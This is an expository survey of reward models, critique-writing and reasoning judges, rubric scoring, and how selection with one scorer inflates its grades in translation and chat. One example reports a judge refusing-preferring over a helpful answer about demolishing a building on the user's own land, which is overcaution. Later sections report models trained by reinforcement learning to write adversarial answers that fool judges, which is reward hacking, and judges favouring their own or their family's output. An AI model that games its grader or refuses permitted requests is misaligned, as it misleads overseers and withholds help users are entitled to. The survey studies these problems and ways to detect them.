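A critique can also help a reward model. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a language model critique each answer, attached the critique to the answer, and trained an ordinary reward model on the combined text. The same critic had to critique every new answer before the reward model could score it.

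Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the average RewardBench accuracy of reward models trained on 5,000 preference pairs, by 16 percentage points for a seven-billion-parameter model and 14 points for a 35-billion-parameter one. The larger model did better than it had with 200,000 pairs and no critiques. Ye and colleagues therefore estimate that a pair with good critiques can be as useful as 40 pairs without critiques.

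That estimate applies to a favourable case. Without critiques, the 35-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 pairs got 25% of the chat comparisons right, worse than guessing. Critiques from Command R+, a weaker critic than GPT-4 Turbo, gave almost no overall benefit once there were 200,000 pairs. Critiques from the weakest critic made the smaller reward model worse. A starting model already trained on a lot of preference data also did better on most tests without critiques.

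Critique-out-loud, or CLoud, combines a critic and a reward model. The model reads a prompt and an answer, then writes a critique with its ordinary final layer. A separate scoring layer then produces a number based on the prompt, answer and critique. The critiques CLoud learned from came from a stronger model.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, designed Critic-RM to work without a stronger teacher:

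1. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. The developer keeps a preference pair only if the chosen answer has the higher average score.
3. The same model rates the critiques and keeps the best two for each answer, or combines the ten into summaries.
4. The developer trains the model both to write these critiques and to score answers.
5. In use, the model writes a critique and then scores the answer. It can also write several critiques and average the resulting scores.

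The two tasks in step 4 need different amounts of training. Seeing many critiques helps the model write them, but a reward model tends to overfit after one pass through the preference pairs. Critic-RM therefore changes the weight λ during training:

loss = λ × critique loss + (1 − λ) × preference loss

In the first of two training passes, λ is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques. In the second, λ falls steadily to 0.1, so training gradually shifts to mostly scoring.

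Yu, Chen and colleagues also retrained earlier methods on the same data and from the same starting model, so the comparison is a fair test of what critiques add.

| Method | RewardBench | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 86.4 | 88.0 | 83.8 |
| Critiques from a separate model, as in Ye and colleagues | 87.3 | 88.5 | 86.3 |
| CLoud, one critique | 87.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 |
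| CLoud, average of 32 critiques | 88.5 | 89.3 | 91.5 |

CLoud's largest gain was on safety questions, and a single critique didn't improve its accuracy on reasoning. Yu, Chen and colleagues report larger gains for Critic-RM, of 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and judges.

Averaging critiques for data selection takes a lot of compute. If each critique has 200 tokens, scoring 32 answers to one prompt with 32 critiques each requires generating about 205,000 tokens. A standard reward model can score the same answers without generating any.

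### Judges trained to reason first

Some newer judges learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The judge reads a prompt and usually two answers, and it receives a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the preference label and −1 if it doesn't.

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several judgments of the same pair and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose right judgments earn +1, wrong ones earn −1, and six of eight are right. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each right judgment gets a weight of (1 − 0.5)/0.87 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes the reasoning behind the right verdicts more likely and the reasoning behind the wrong ones less likely. If all eight verdicts agree, every weight is zero and the judge learns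 nothing from that pair.

J1 (2025) and RM-R1 (2025) use this kind of training. J1 learns to set out criteria and compare the answers with a reference answer it writes itself. RM-R1 learns first from examples of rubrics and reasoning, then from rewards for correct verdicts. DeepSeek-GRM (2025) writes principles for each prompt, critiques the answers against them, and scores each answer.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, compared J1 and RM-R1 with reward models that return a single number.

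| Scorer | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward model | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Reward model | 94.3 | 70.0 | 66.5 |
| J1-Llama-70B | Reasoning judge | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| J1-Llama-8B | Reasoning judge | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | Reasoning judge | 89.0 | 73.1 | 64.8 |

The larger J1 model had a clear lead on RM-Bench, where the worse answer can have the more attractive style. The best reward model led on the other two benchmarks. Part of its lead on JudgeBench may come from that benchmark's stricter scoring rule for judges. This rule seems to have applied to the smaller J1 model, since that model scored 42.0, well below 50.

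Small differences in such tables mean little. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists the same RM-R1 model at 79.1 on RM-Bench, six points higher than Zhu and colleagues do. It also lists the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM at 86.0 on RewardBench and 72.7 on RM-Bench.

More seriously, both comparisons leave out the eight-billion-parameter Skywork V2 reward model. *Skill-RM* lists it at 92.8 on RM-Bench and 80.0 on JudgeBench, higher than every model in the table above. Reasoning can improve a judge, but a well-trained reward model can still be more accurate without generating any text.

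### Scoring against a written rubric

For the file-access task, a rubric might require the function to reject "/safedir_old", resolve symbolic links and return a file object. A reader can then see which requirement an answer failed.

Automatically written rubrics are often too long. Liu and colleagues found that most examples in an existing dataset had at least seven criteria. When they randomly deleted some criteria from the training data, the reward model's accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points.

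CDRRM starts from the differences between a chosen and a rejected answer. A large language model analyses both answers and must support each point by quoting the relevant requirement in the prompt and the matching passage in the answer. It then condenses the differences into a rubric of a few criteria. The researchers keep a rubric only if a judge using it picks the chosen answer. They used 3,000 examples to train a rubric writer and another 3,000 to train a judge that follows its rubrics.

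The 14-billion-parameter version of CDRRM scored 92.8 on RewardBench and 87.6 on RM-Bench. On RM-Bench's hardest comparisons it scored 83.4, while INF-ORM scored 44.8, so the rubrics seem to have kept the judge focused on content. Most of the benefit came without training the judge. With the rubrics, an untrained eight-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8 across three benchmarks, and training raised this to 87.0. Both versions of CDRRM still scored below Skywork V2 on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

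The rubric writer sees both answers before it writes the criteria, so the same prompt can have a different rubric for each pair of answers. This is acceptable for choosing between two answers, but a fixed rubric for each prompt would be safer for ranking many models because it would apply the same criteria to every model.

### Reasoning only when the judge is unsure

Many comparisons are too easy to need a written explanation. CAMEL, from Zhu and colleagues, gives a quick verdict first and writes out its reasoning only when its confidence in that verdict is low.

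The method relies on the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes a simple version called GenRM, which asks whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. CAMEL instead asks which of two answers is better and measures the gap between the two possible verdicts:

confidence = |ln P(A) − ln P(B)|

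The default threshold is 5, so the judge skips the reasoning only if one verdict is at least e⁵ (about 148) times as likely as the other, or about 99.3% against 0.7%. Otherwise, it compares the answers in writing and gives a final verdict, which may differ from the first.

During training, Zhu and colleagues force the first verdict to be A in one copy of each example and B in another, and they reward only the final verdict. A judge that always repeated its first verdict would be right on one copy and wrong on the other, for an average reward of zero, so the judge has to learn to correct its first verdict when it is wrong.

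In one example, the question is how close the curve y = ½x² − 9 comes to the origin. The squared distance is x² + (½x² − 9)², which expands to ¼x⁴ − 8x² + 81 and has a minimum of 17. One answer uses calculus but gets the expansion wrong and arrives at 81. CAMEL's quick verdict favoured this answer, with a confidence of 4.36. Because that was below the threshold, CAMEL then redid the algebra and changed its verdict.

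The table shows results for a version of CAMEL with 14 billion parameters. The last two rows describe the version with a threshold of 5.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, quick verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Accuracy, reasoning below the threshold | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% |
| Accuracy, always reasoning | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% |
| Share of pairs that triggered reasoning | 32.7% | 41.3% | 66.1% |
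| Average tokens written per pair | 298 | 505 | 1,114 |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, reasoning only below the threshold achieved about 70% of the gain from always reasoning. It also used far fewer tokens than a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, which wrote about 900 per pair on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench. The accuracy figures are not exact, because Zhu and colleagues report results elsewhere in the paper that differ by up to three percentage points for the same threshold.

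Training may explain much of the improvement on RM-Bench. A related model trained by reinforcement learning to give only a verdict scored 83.5 there, and adding written reasoning raised this to 84.0. On JudgeBench, which tests harder questions with definite answers, reasoning raised the same model's score from 62.9 to 74.2. Written reasoning therefore seems most worth the extra tokens when the judge has to work out which answer is correct.

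Confidence is also an imperfect guide to when reasoning is needed. On RM-Bench, 12.5% of CAMEL's confident verdicts were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected 44% of those mistakes. In one RewardBench example, the judge confidently preferred a refusal to a helpful answer about demolishing an old building on the user's own land. Forcing it to reason didn't help, because it still treated the request as harmful.

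### Choosing and revising answers

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested whether judges help language models produce better answers. Their benchmark, JETTS, covers mathematics, code and following instructions. In the selection test, each judge chose among ten answers from the same model. One was the greedy answer, written at temperature zero, and the other nine were random samples. The score for a judge is:

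helpfulness = (judge's result − greedy result) / (best possible result − greedy result)

A score of zero means the judge did no better than always using the greedy answer. Random selection scored −0.193, because random samples were usually worse than the greedy answer. The last column of the table converts each score into an approximate recovery, the share of a perfect scorer's gain over random choice that the judge achieved.

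| Scorer | Helpfulness | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B, judge | 0.177 | 31% |
| SFR-Judge 70B, judge | 0.171 | 31% |
| Best of three reward models | 0.113 | 26% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B, judge | 0.039 | 19% |
| SFR-Judge 8B, judge | 0.035 | 19% |

The two best judges outperformed the best reward model, but size may explain much of their lead. They had 70 billion parameters, while the reward models had 8 or 27 billion. The top judge also doesn't write critiques, so its result isn't evidence for judges that do. The judges compared answers in pairs, which takes 45 comparisons for ten answers, while a reward model scores each answer once.

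The judges helped most on instruction-following tasks, but usually led to worse code than the greedy answer. On two sets of mathematics problems, no judge reliably beat a majority vote among the sampled answers.

In the revision test, a judge critiqued a model's greedy answer, and the model could revise it up to nine times. The judge then chose among all the versions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues counted the critiques as useful only if the chosen version beat both the greedy answer and the judge's choice from ten separate samples. No judge's critiques met this standard overall. On average, the chosen versions were 0.4% to 5.9% worse than the better of those two alternatives.

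The critiques often focused on style. Some praised a wrong answer for being easy to follow and contained nothing that would prompt a correction. Others made trivial complaints about a correct answer, and the revision sometimes introduced a mistake. One model revised its answers frequently, but the judges still chose the original more often than any single revision.

These judges date from 2024, so newer critics may do better. Critic-RM's critiques, for example, improved the accuracy of corrected reasoning by 2.5% to 3.2%. But that test did not compare revising answers with using the same computation to generate new ones. Saunders and colleagues made this comparison in 2022 and found that choosing the best of several critiques and revising the answer based on it was only about as good as choosing the best of several new answers.

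### Critiques that persuade without being right

A critique can sound convincing and still be wrong. Saunders and colleagues warn that people may be unable to distinguish a misleading critique of a good answer from a sound critique of a bad one. Training can make this worse. A critic trained on human ratings can get a high rating for an obscure claim that the rater can't check. A judge rewarded only for its verdict can give the wrong reason and still get full reward. Critic-RM's filter has a similar weakness, because it checks whether a critique's score agrees with the preference label but not whether its criticisms are true.

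One remedy is to compare the critique with criticisms that people have written. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) measures precision, the share of the critic's points that match a human one, and recall, the share of the human points that the critic found. It combines them into a single score:

critique score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a critic makes five points, people make four, and three match. Precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75, and the F1 score is 0.67. A critic that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons would get a low score.

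The result depends on how the critique is divided into points. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses a language model to extract each claim with an exact quotation from the critique. The model is told not to correct mistakes, add evidence or drop weak claims. It doesn't see the human criticisms or the right verdict, so it can't tailor the claims to match them.

If a critic is scored against human criticisms, finding a real fault that people missed lowers its precision. CriticGPT caught many bugs that human reviewers overlooked, which is where a critic is most useful. Planted bugs avoid this problem because the person who adds a bug knows where it is. But they don't help assess other faults the critic reports, and they may differ from the mistakes models make naturally.

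A language model can also judge the critiques. *ReflectRM* (2026) includes a prompt for judging which of two critiques is more accurate, fair and well reasoned, regardless of length or order. This needs no human criticisms, but a persuasive critique could mislead the second judge too. Testing a claim directly is safer where possible. In the file-access example, a programmer can create a file in "/safedir_old" and see whether the function opens it. Claims about the tone of a letter or the quality of advice can't be tested this way, so a developer still needs people to check a sample of the critiques.

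## What happens when one scorer selects the data and grades the result

Suppose a reward model judges answers well, except that it adds half a point to any answer that ends with a one-line summary. Readers don't care whether an answer has a summary. A fifth of the policy's answers have one, and, to keep the arithmetic simple, all its answers to a given prompt are equally good.

A developer samples four answers to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. The kept answer has a summary whenever at least one of the four does, so 59% of the training examples have one. If the fine-tuned model includes summaries at the same rate, its average score rises by about 0.2 points. The reward model also scores its answers higher than the old model's about 70% of the time, counting ties as half, even though the new answers are no better.

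The reward model's bias toward summaries did no harm before selection. Two models that both wrote summaries a fifth of the time would have received the same bonus, so it would have cancelled out in a comparison. Selection made the new model write summaries more often than the old one, so the bonus no longer cancelled out.

### Goodhart's law and metric interference

Goodhart's law, the warning against turning a measure into a target, comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in British monetary policy tended to break down when the authorities relied on them for control. One result of using a measure as a target is over-optimisation, in which quality falls as n grows. A grade can also mislead when quality hasn't fallen, as in the example above.

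Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, study this problem in machine translation and call it metric interference. Normally, a metric M scores a model's output h(x) for a source text x, often with the help of a reference translation r:

score = M(x, h(x), r)

Under interference, the output itself depends on a metric M′, which is either M or a related metric:

score = M(x, h(x; M′), r)

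Interference is direct when the metric chooses among finished outputs, as in best-of-n selection at test time. It is indirect when the metric affects the model's weights, through the choice of training data or through preference training. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more, and their experiments supported this.

### Filtering training data for translation

To test indirect interference, the researchers started with 10 million translation pairs from a public collection. They made one set of 80,000 pairs at random and three more from the 80,000 pairs scored highest by each of CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. These are trained metrics that can score a translation without a reference, much as a reward model scores an answer. The three top-scoring sets contained largely different pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on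 each of the four sets.

The table shows results for English to Chinese, with the best figure for each metric in bold. BLEU counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, and COMET and BLEURT are trained metrics that also use a reference.

| Training data chosen by | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21.70 | 76.78 | 59.71 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
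| CometKiwi | **26.16** | **79.28** | **62.73** | **72.99** | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 24.16 | 77.51 | 59.05 | 68.54 | **74.75** | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 23.07 | 78.74 | 61.87 | 72.08 | 73.81 | **2.44** |

Each filter produced the best model by its own metric. The versions of xCOMET and MetricX that use a reference also gave higher scores to the models trained on data selected by their reference-free counterparts.

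Filtering probably helped. Across nine metrics and three filters, the models trained on filtered data beat the model trained on randomly selected data in 25 of 27 comparisons, including most of those based on word overlap, which wasn't used to select the data. But it isn't clear from the metrics which filter was best. The model trained on data filtered with CometKiwi scores 4.5 points higher than the xCOMET-filtered model on CometKiwi, but 1.5 points lower on xCOMET. The CometKiwi-filtered model also scores higher on BLEU, but word overlap is a crude measure of quality, and nobody rated these models' translations by hand.

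### Choosing translations at test time

For direct interference, the researchers used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a common way to choose among sampled translations. It treats the samples as stand-ins for a reference and returns the candidate that is most similar to them on average:

selected translation = the h with the highest average of u(h, y) over all samples y

The metric u measures how similar two texts are. Suppose u is 0.8 for translations A and B, 0.6 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. A has the highest average similarity to the others, 0.7, so MBR returns A.

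Best-of-n scores each candidate separately, so 20 candidates need 20 scorings, while MBR needs about 400 comparisons. The two methods can also fail differently, because MBR favours agreement among the candidates and can return a mistake that many of them share.

Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 candidates per sentence from a seven-billion-parameter translation model and selected among them with four metrics. They compared the results with greedy decoding, or sampling at temperature zero. These are the English-to-Chinese results:

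| Selecting metric | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 |
| chrF (character overlap) | 43.97 | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.2 points but lowered BLEU by more than four points. Most metrics had moved in the same direction with filtered training data. COMET and BLEURT also gave conflicting scores to each other's selections in this language pair, although trained metrics agreed in the other three.

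Language-model judges produced the same pattern in Chinese-to-English translation. When Prometheus 2 selected the translations, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. A second judge, InstructScore, also rated Prometheus's selections slightly above the greedy translations, so a developer who used one judge to select and the other to check would have seen an improvement that the translation metrics did not support.

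A minority of sentences caused most of the disagreement between COMET and chrF. Under COMET selection, the two metrics still moved in the same direction for about 63% of sentences, while most of the rest improved on COMET but not on chrF. Human ratings are needed to determine whether those translations got worse, because a good translation can use different words from the reference and so have lower word overlap.

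### What human raters found

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) at Google sampled 128 translations per text from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with various metrics, using either MBR or plain best-of-n. Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Each translation received between 0 (no errors) and 25 penalty points.

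Selecting translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, and in some language pairs it was significantly worse. One method, best-of-128 with the reference-free version of MetricX, is close to how a developer would use a reward model. Raters considered its choices worse than the greedy translations, but six other trained metrics scored its choices higher, so using a different metric for evaluation did not reveal the problem.

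In one example, a Chinese customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. Two metrics selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave this translation 11 penalty points, compared with 1 for the greedy translation, while one of the metrics, XCOMET-XXL, gave it a perfect score. Two metrics that had not selected it, CometKiwi and COMET, scored it below the greedy translation.

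Single-metric selection tended to make translations more fluent in widely used languages but less accurate in most language pairs. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection helped more in earlier studies because older models wrote less fluently and had more to gain. Their study used only one rater per passage, and its results varied across types of text. For English to German, best-of-128 selection with MetricX raised the penalty from 1.95 to 3.28 on news but lowered it from 3.59 to 2.60 on speech.

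### Chat models graded by their teachers

Tests on chat models have mostly used language-model judges instead of reward models. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the model that supplies training data also judges the student model trained on it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned small models on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare these students in pairs.

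They measured leakage by comparing how two judges rate the same student:

leakage = (win rate from the student's own teacher − average of the two judges' win rates) / that average

If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher is the judge and 40% when the other model is, the leakage is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. The final score averages this figure over the two students. The table shows how the score depended on the judge's role, for students trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

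| The judge's link to the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| It wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on its answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from a newer series in its family wrote them | 2.8% |
| It chose the better answer in each pair, for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to one scorer doing both jobs, because the judge selected answers without writing them. If the students are otherwise equal, a score of 5.2% means a win rate of about 52.6% from the teacher and 47.4% from the other judge. The effect is small, but the judge chose between only two answers to each prompt. Choosing the best of 16 would select much more strongly for the judge's preferences.

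Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The measure detects only differences between judges, so this doesn't prove that the two were fair. If both judges favoured the same style, their shared bias would cancel out.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on recognition. Much of the bias came from presentation. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping the content, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

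These experiments show that training a model on data that reflects a judge's preferences can raise the grade that judge gives it. None of them used a reward model both to pick the best of many chat answers for fine-tuning and to grade the fine-tuned model.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge can also favour a model it had no part in training. It can favour its own answers (self-preference) or those of models from the same developer's series (family preference).

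A judge from a strong model family may be right to prefer models from its own family, which makes family bias hard to measure. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that the obvious measure, how much more often a judge picks its own family than other families, mostly reflected how good each family was. The study instead kept the candidate family fixed and changed the judge. Qwen models won 62.0% of comparisons under a Qwen judge and 54.4% under the other judges. Models from the weaker Yi family won 49.7% under a Yi judge and 42.1% under the other judges. All four families tested did better under their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

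Familiarity with the text may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Judges assigned each token of those answers about twice the probability they assigned to tokens from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026), a medical study, found a similar pattern. Its judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, though this average includes answers the judges wrote themselves.

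Clear criteria don't remove the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether code would pass particular tests, then checked the answers with a program. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to approve failing code if it had written the code itself than if an unrelated model had. Part of the reason is that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, but when problems were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than four points out of 100.

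Other evidence suggests that many studies overstate self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Only about half of the earlier results they re-examined remained statistically significant. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 33.5% of the vote, but gave other models' wrong answers a larger share. But Gemma 2 9B still clearly favoured its own weaker answers on AlpacaEval.

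However, uncertainty can't fully explain the family results. It moves a judge's win rates towards 50%, which could account for Yi's rise from 42.1% to 49.7%, but Qwen's win rate moved away from 50% under its own judge.

### Why a related scorer still exaggerates the gain

A common precaution is to select with one scorer and grade with another. How well this works depends on which errors the scorers share. Suppose two reward models, A and B, learned from the same preference data, so both overrate certain features. Each score has three independent parts with equal variance:

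score = true quality + shared bias + the scorer's own error

Selecting the best of 16 answers with A raises A's average score by 3.06 points, if all three parts follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Each part contributes a third of the increase. The gain then depends on the grader:

| Grader | What it measures | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human judgment | Quality | 1.02 |
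| Unrelated scorer | Quality + an unrelated error | 1.02 |
| Reward model B | Quality + shared bias + its own error | 2.04 |
| Reward model A | Quality + shared bias + its own error | 3.06 |

Grading with B removes the effect of A's own errors, but the measured gain is still twice the true gain. If the developer's change had increased only the shared bias, B's scores would have shown an improvement that didn't exist.

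Any two good scorers should agree about quality, so some correlation between their scores is expected. Correlation that remains among answers of equal quality is a problem because it means the scorers share errors, and measuring it requires trusted ratings. Two reward models may share a base model, preference data or the judge that labelled the data, so a developer can't assume that their errors are independent.

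Training can also exploit weaknesses that several judges share. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning with reasoning judges taught chat models to write adversarial answers that got undeservedly high scores. These answers also scored well with a separate, stronger judge and on Arena-Hard. Reinforcement learning optimizes a judge's score more strongly than filtering does, but the result shows that exploits can transfer between judges.

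A different kind of scorer avoids shared errors but may be too inaccurate to help. Pombal and colleagues tested this on a translation system that had used COMET for MBR. Automatic metrics ranked the system first in all 11 language pairs of a 2024 competition, but human raters did not. The character-overlap metric chrF had not influenced the system, but it measures translation quality much less accurately than COMET. When the researchers compared the system with its rivals, chrF's agreement with the human rankings was 0.60, against 0.83 for COMET, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

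### Combining several scorers

Combining scorers worked well for selection in the human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues. Their best method ranked the 128 candidates with each metric and chose the candidate with the best average rank. It used both trained and word-overlap metrics, so a candidate that scored well only because of one metric's weakness would usually rank poorly under the others. Raters gave the method's choices significantly fewer penalty points than greedy translations overall, and it was the best method in five of the six language pairs.

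Averaging reward models reduces their separate errors but not the errors they share. In the example with A and B, selecting with the average of ten such reward models would raise the true gain from 1.02 to 1.22 points. An eleventh reward model with the same bias would still overstate that gain, measuring it as 2.44 points. Each scorer used for selection also leaves one fewer for grading.

Combining judges has a similar effect on evaluation. In the rubric tests by Pombal, Rei and Martins, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Including accurate judges mattered more than including many families.

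### Correcting the scores

Another approach is to estimate what the score would have been without interference. Pombal and colleagues developed MintAdjust to do this in three steps:

1. Collect translations that no metric helped to select, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model to predict each COMET score from the other scores.
3. For translations selected with COMET, replace the COMET score with the regression's prediction.

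If ordinary translations with certain scores on other metrics usually get 85 from COMET, the method assigns 85 to a selected translation with those same scores, even if COMET gives it 88. The method needs no human ratings, but it doesn't remove any bias that the other metrics share with COMET.

MintAdjust agreed with human rankings only slightly more than plain COMET did, scoring 0.8278 to COMET's 0.8277. Against the strongest rival systems, MintAdjust scored 0.685 and COMET 0.678. A version of MintAdjust that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866, but the researchers found that combination by trying many on the same test. They also tested only one system affected by interference, and the interference was direct.

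*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the scores before selection. MBR scores every candidate against every sample. The method breaks the resulting table into patterns, keeps the strongest one or two, and uses the simplified table to select a candidate. The idea is that agreement about quality forms a strong pattern, while a metric's quirks are scattered. When BLEURT was the selecting metric, keeping one pattern lowered the BLEURT score by 1.0 point and raised BLEU by 0.6 and COMET by 0.1.

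The researchers used no human ratings, so it's unclear whether the translations improved. A consistent bias, such as a bonus for summaries, could also be part of the strongest pattern, in which case the method would keep it. The method doesn't apply to ordinary best-of-n, which has only one score per answer and so no table to simplify.

Li and colleagues compared several ways to correct a language-model judge's bias toward its own students, using answers that people had already judged. Before correction, GPT-4 wrongly favoured its own students 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured their opponents. Changing the judge's instructions or paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce this gap, but adjusting the verdicts with a held-out set reduced it to 7.3 points.

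### Checking with people

Human ratings avoid the errors that automatic scorers share, provided people rate answers sampled after training. Checking a reward model on answers sampled before training isn't enough, because selection changes how often its weaknesses matter. In the summary example, the developer needs people to compare the fine-tuned model's summaries with the old model's, or preferably with those of a model trained on random choices from the same samples, as in the experiment Lambert proposed.

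Raters shouldn't know which model wrote each answer, and the prompts shouldn't have been used in training or to choose n. If the developer repeatedly uses the same human ratings to choose between versions, those ratings become a target too. Keeping a final set of ratings that is used only once avoids this.

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), the organisers of the annual machine translation competition warn that their preliminary automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose translations. The official ranking relies on human evaluation instead.

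A useful check can be fairly small. With 500 comparisons, each on a different prompt, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish the 70% win rate in the summary example from no improvement, but not to confirm a gain of one or two points. At $5 per human judgment, the figure Saha and colleagues used, the check would cost $2,500.
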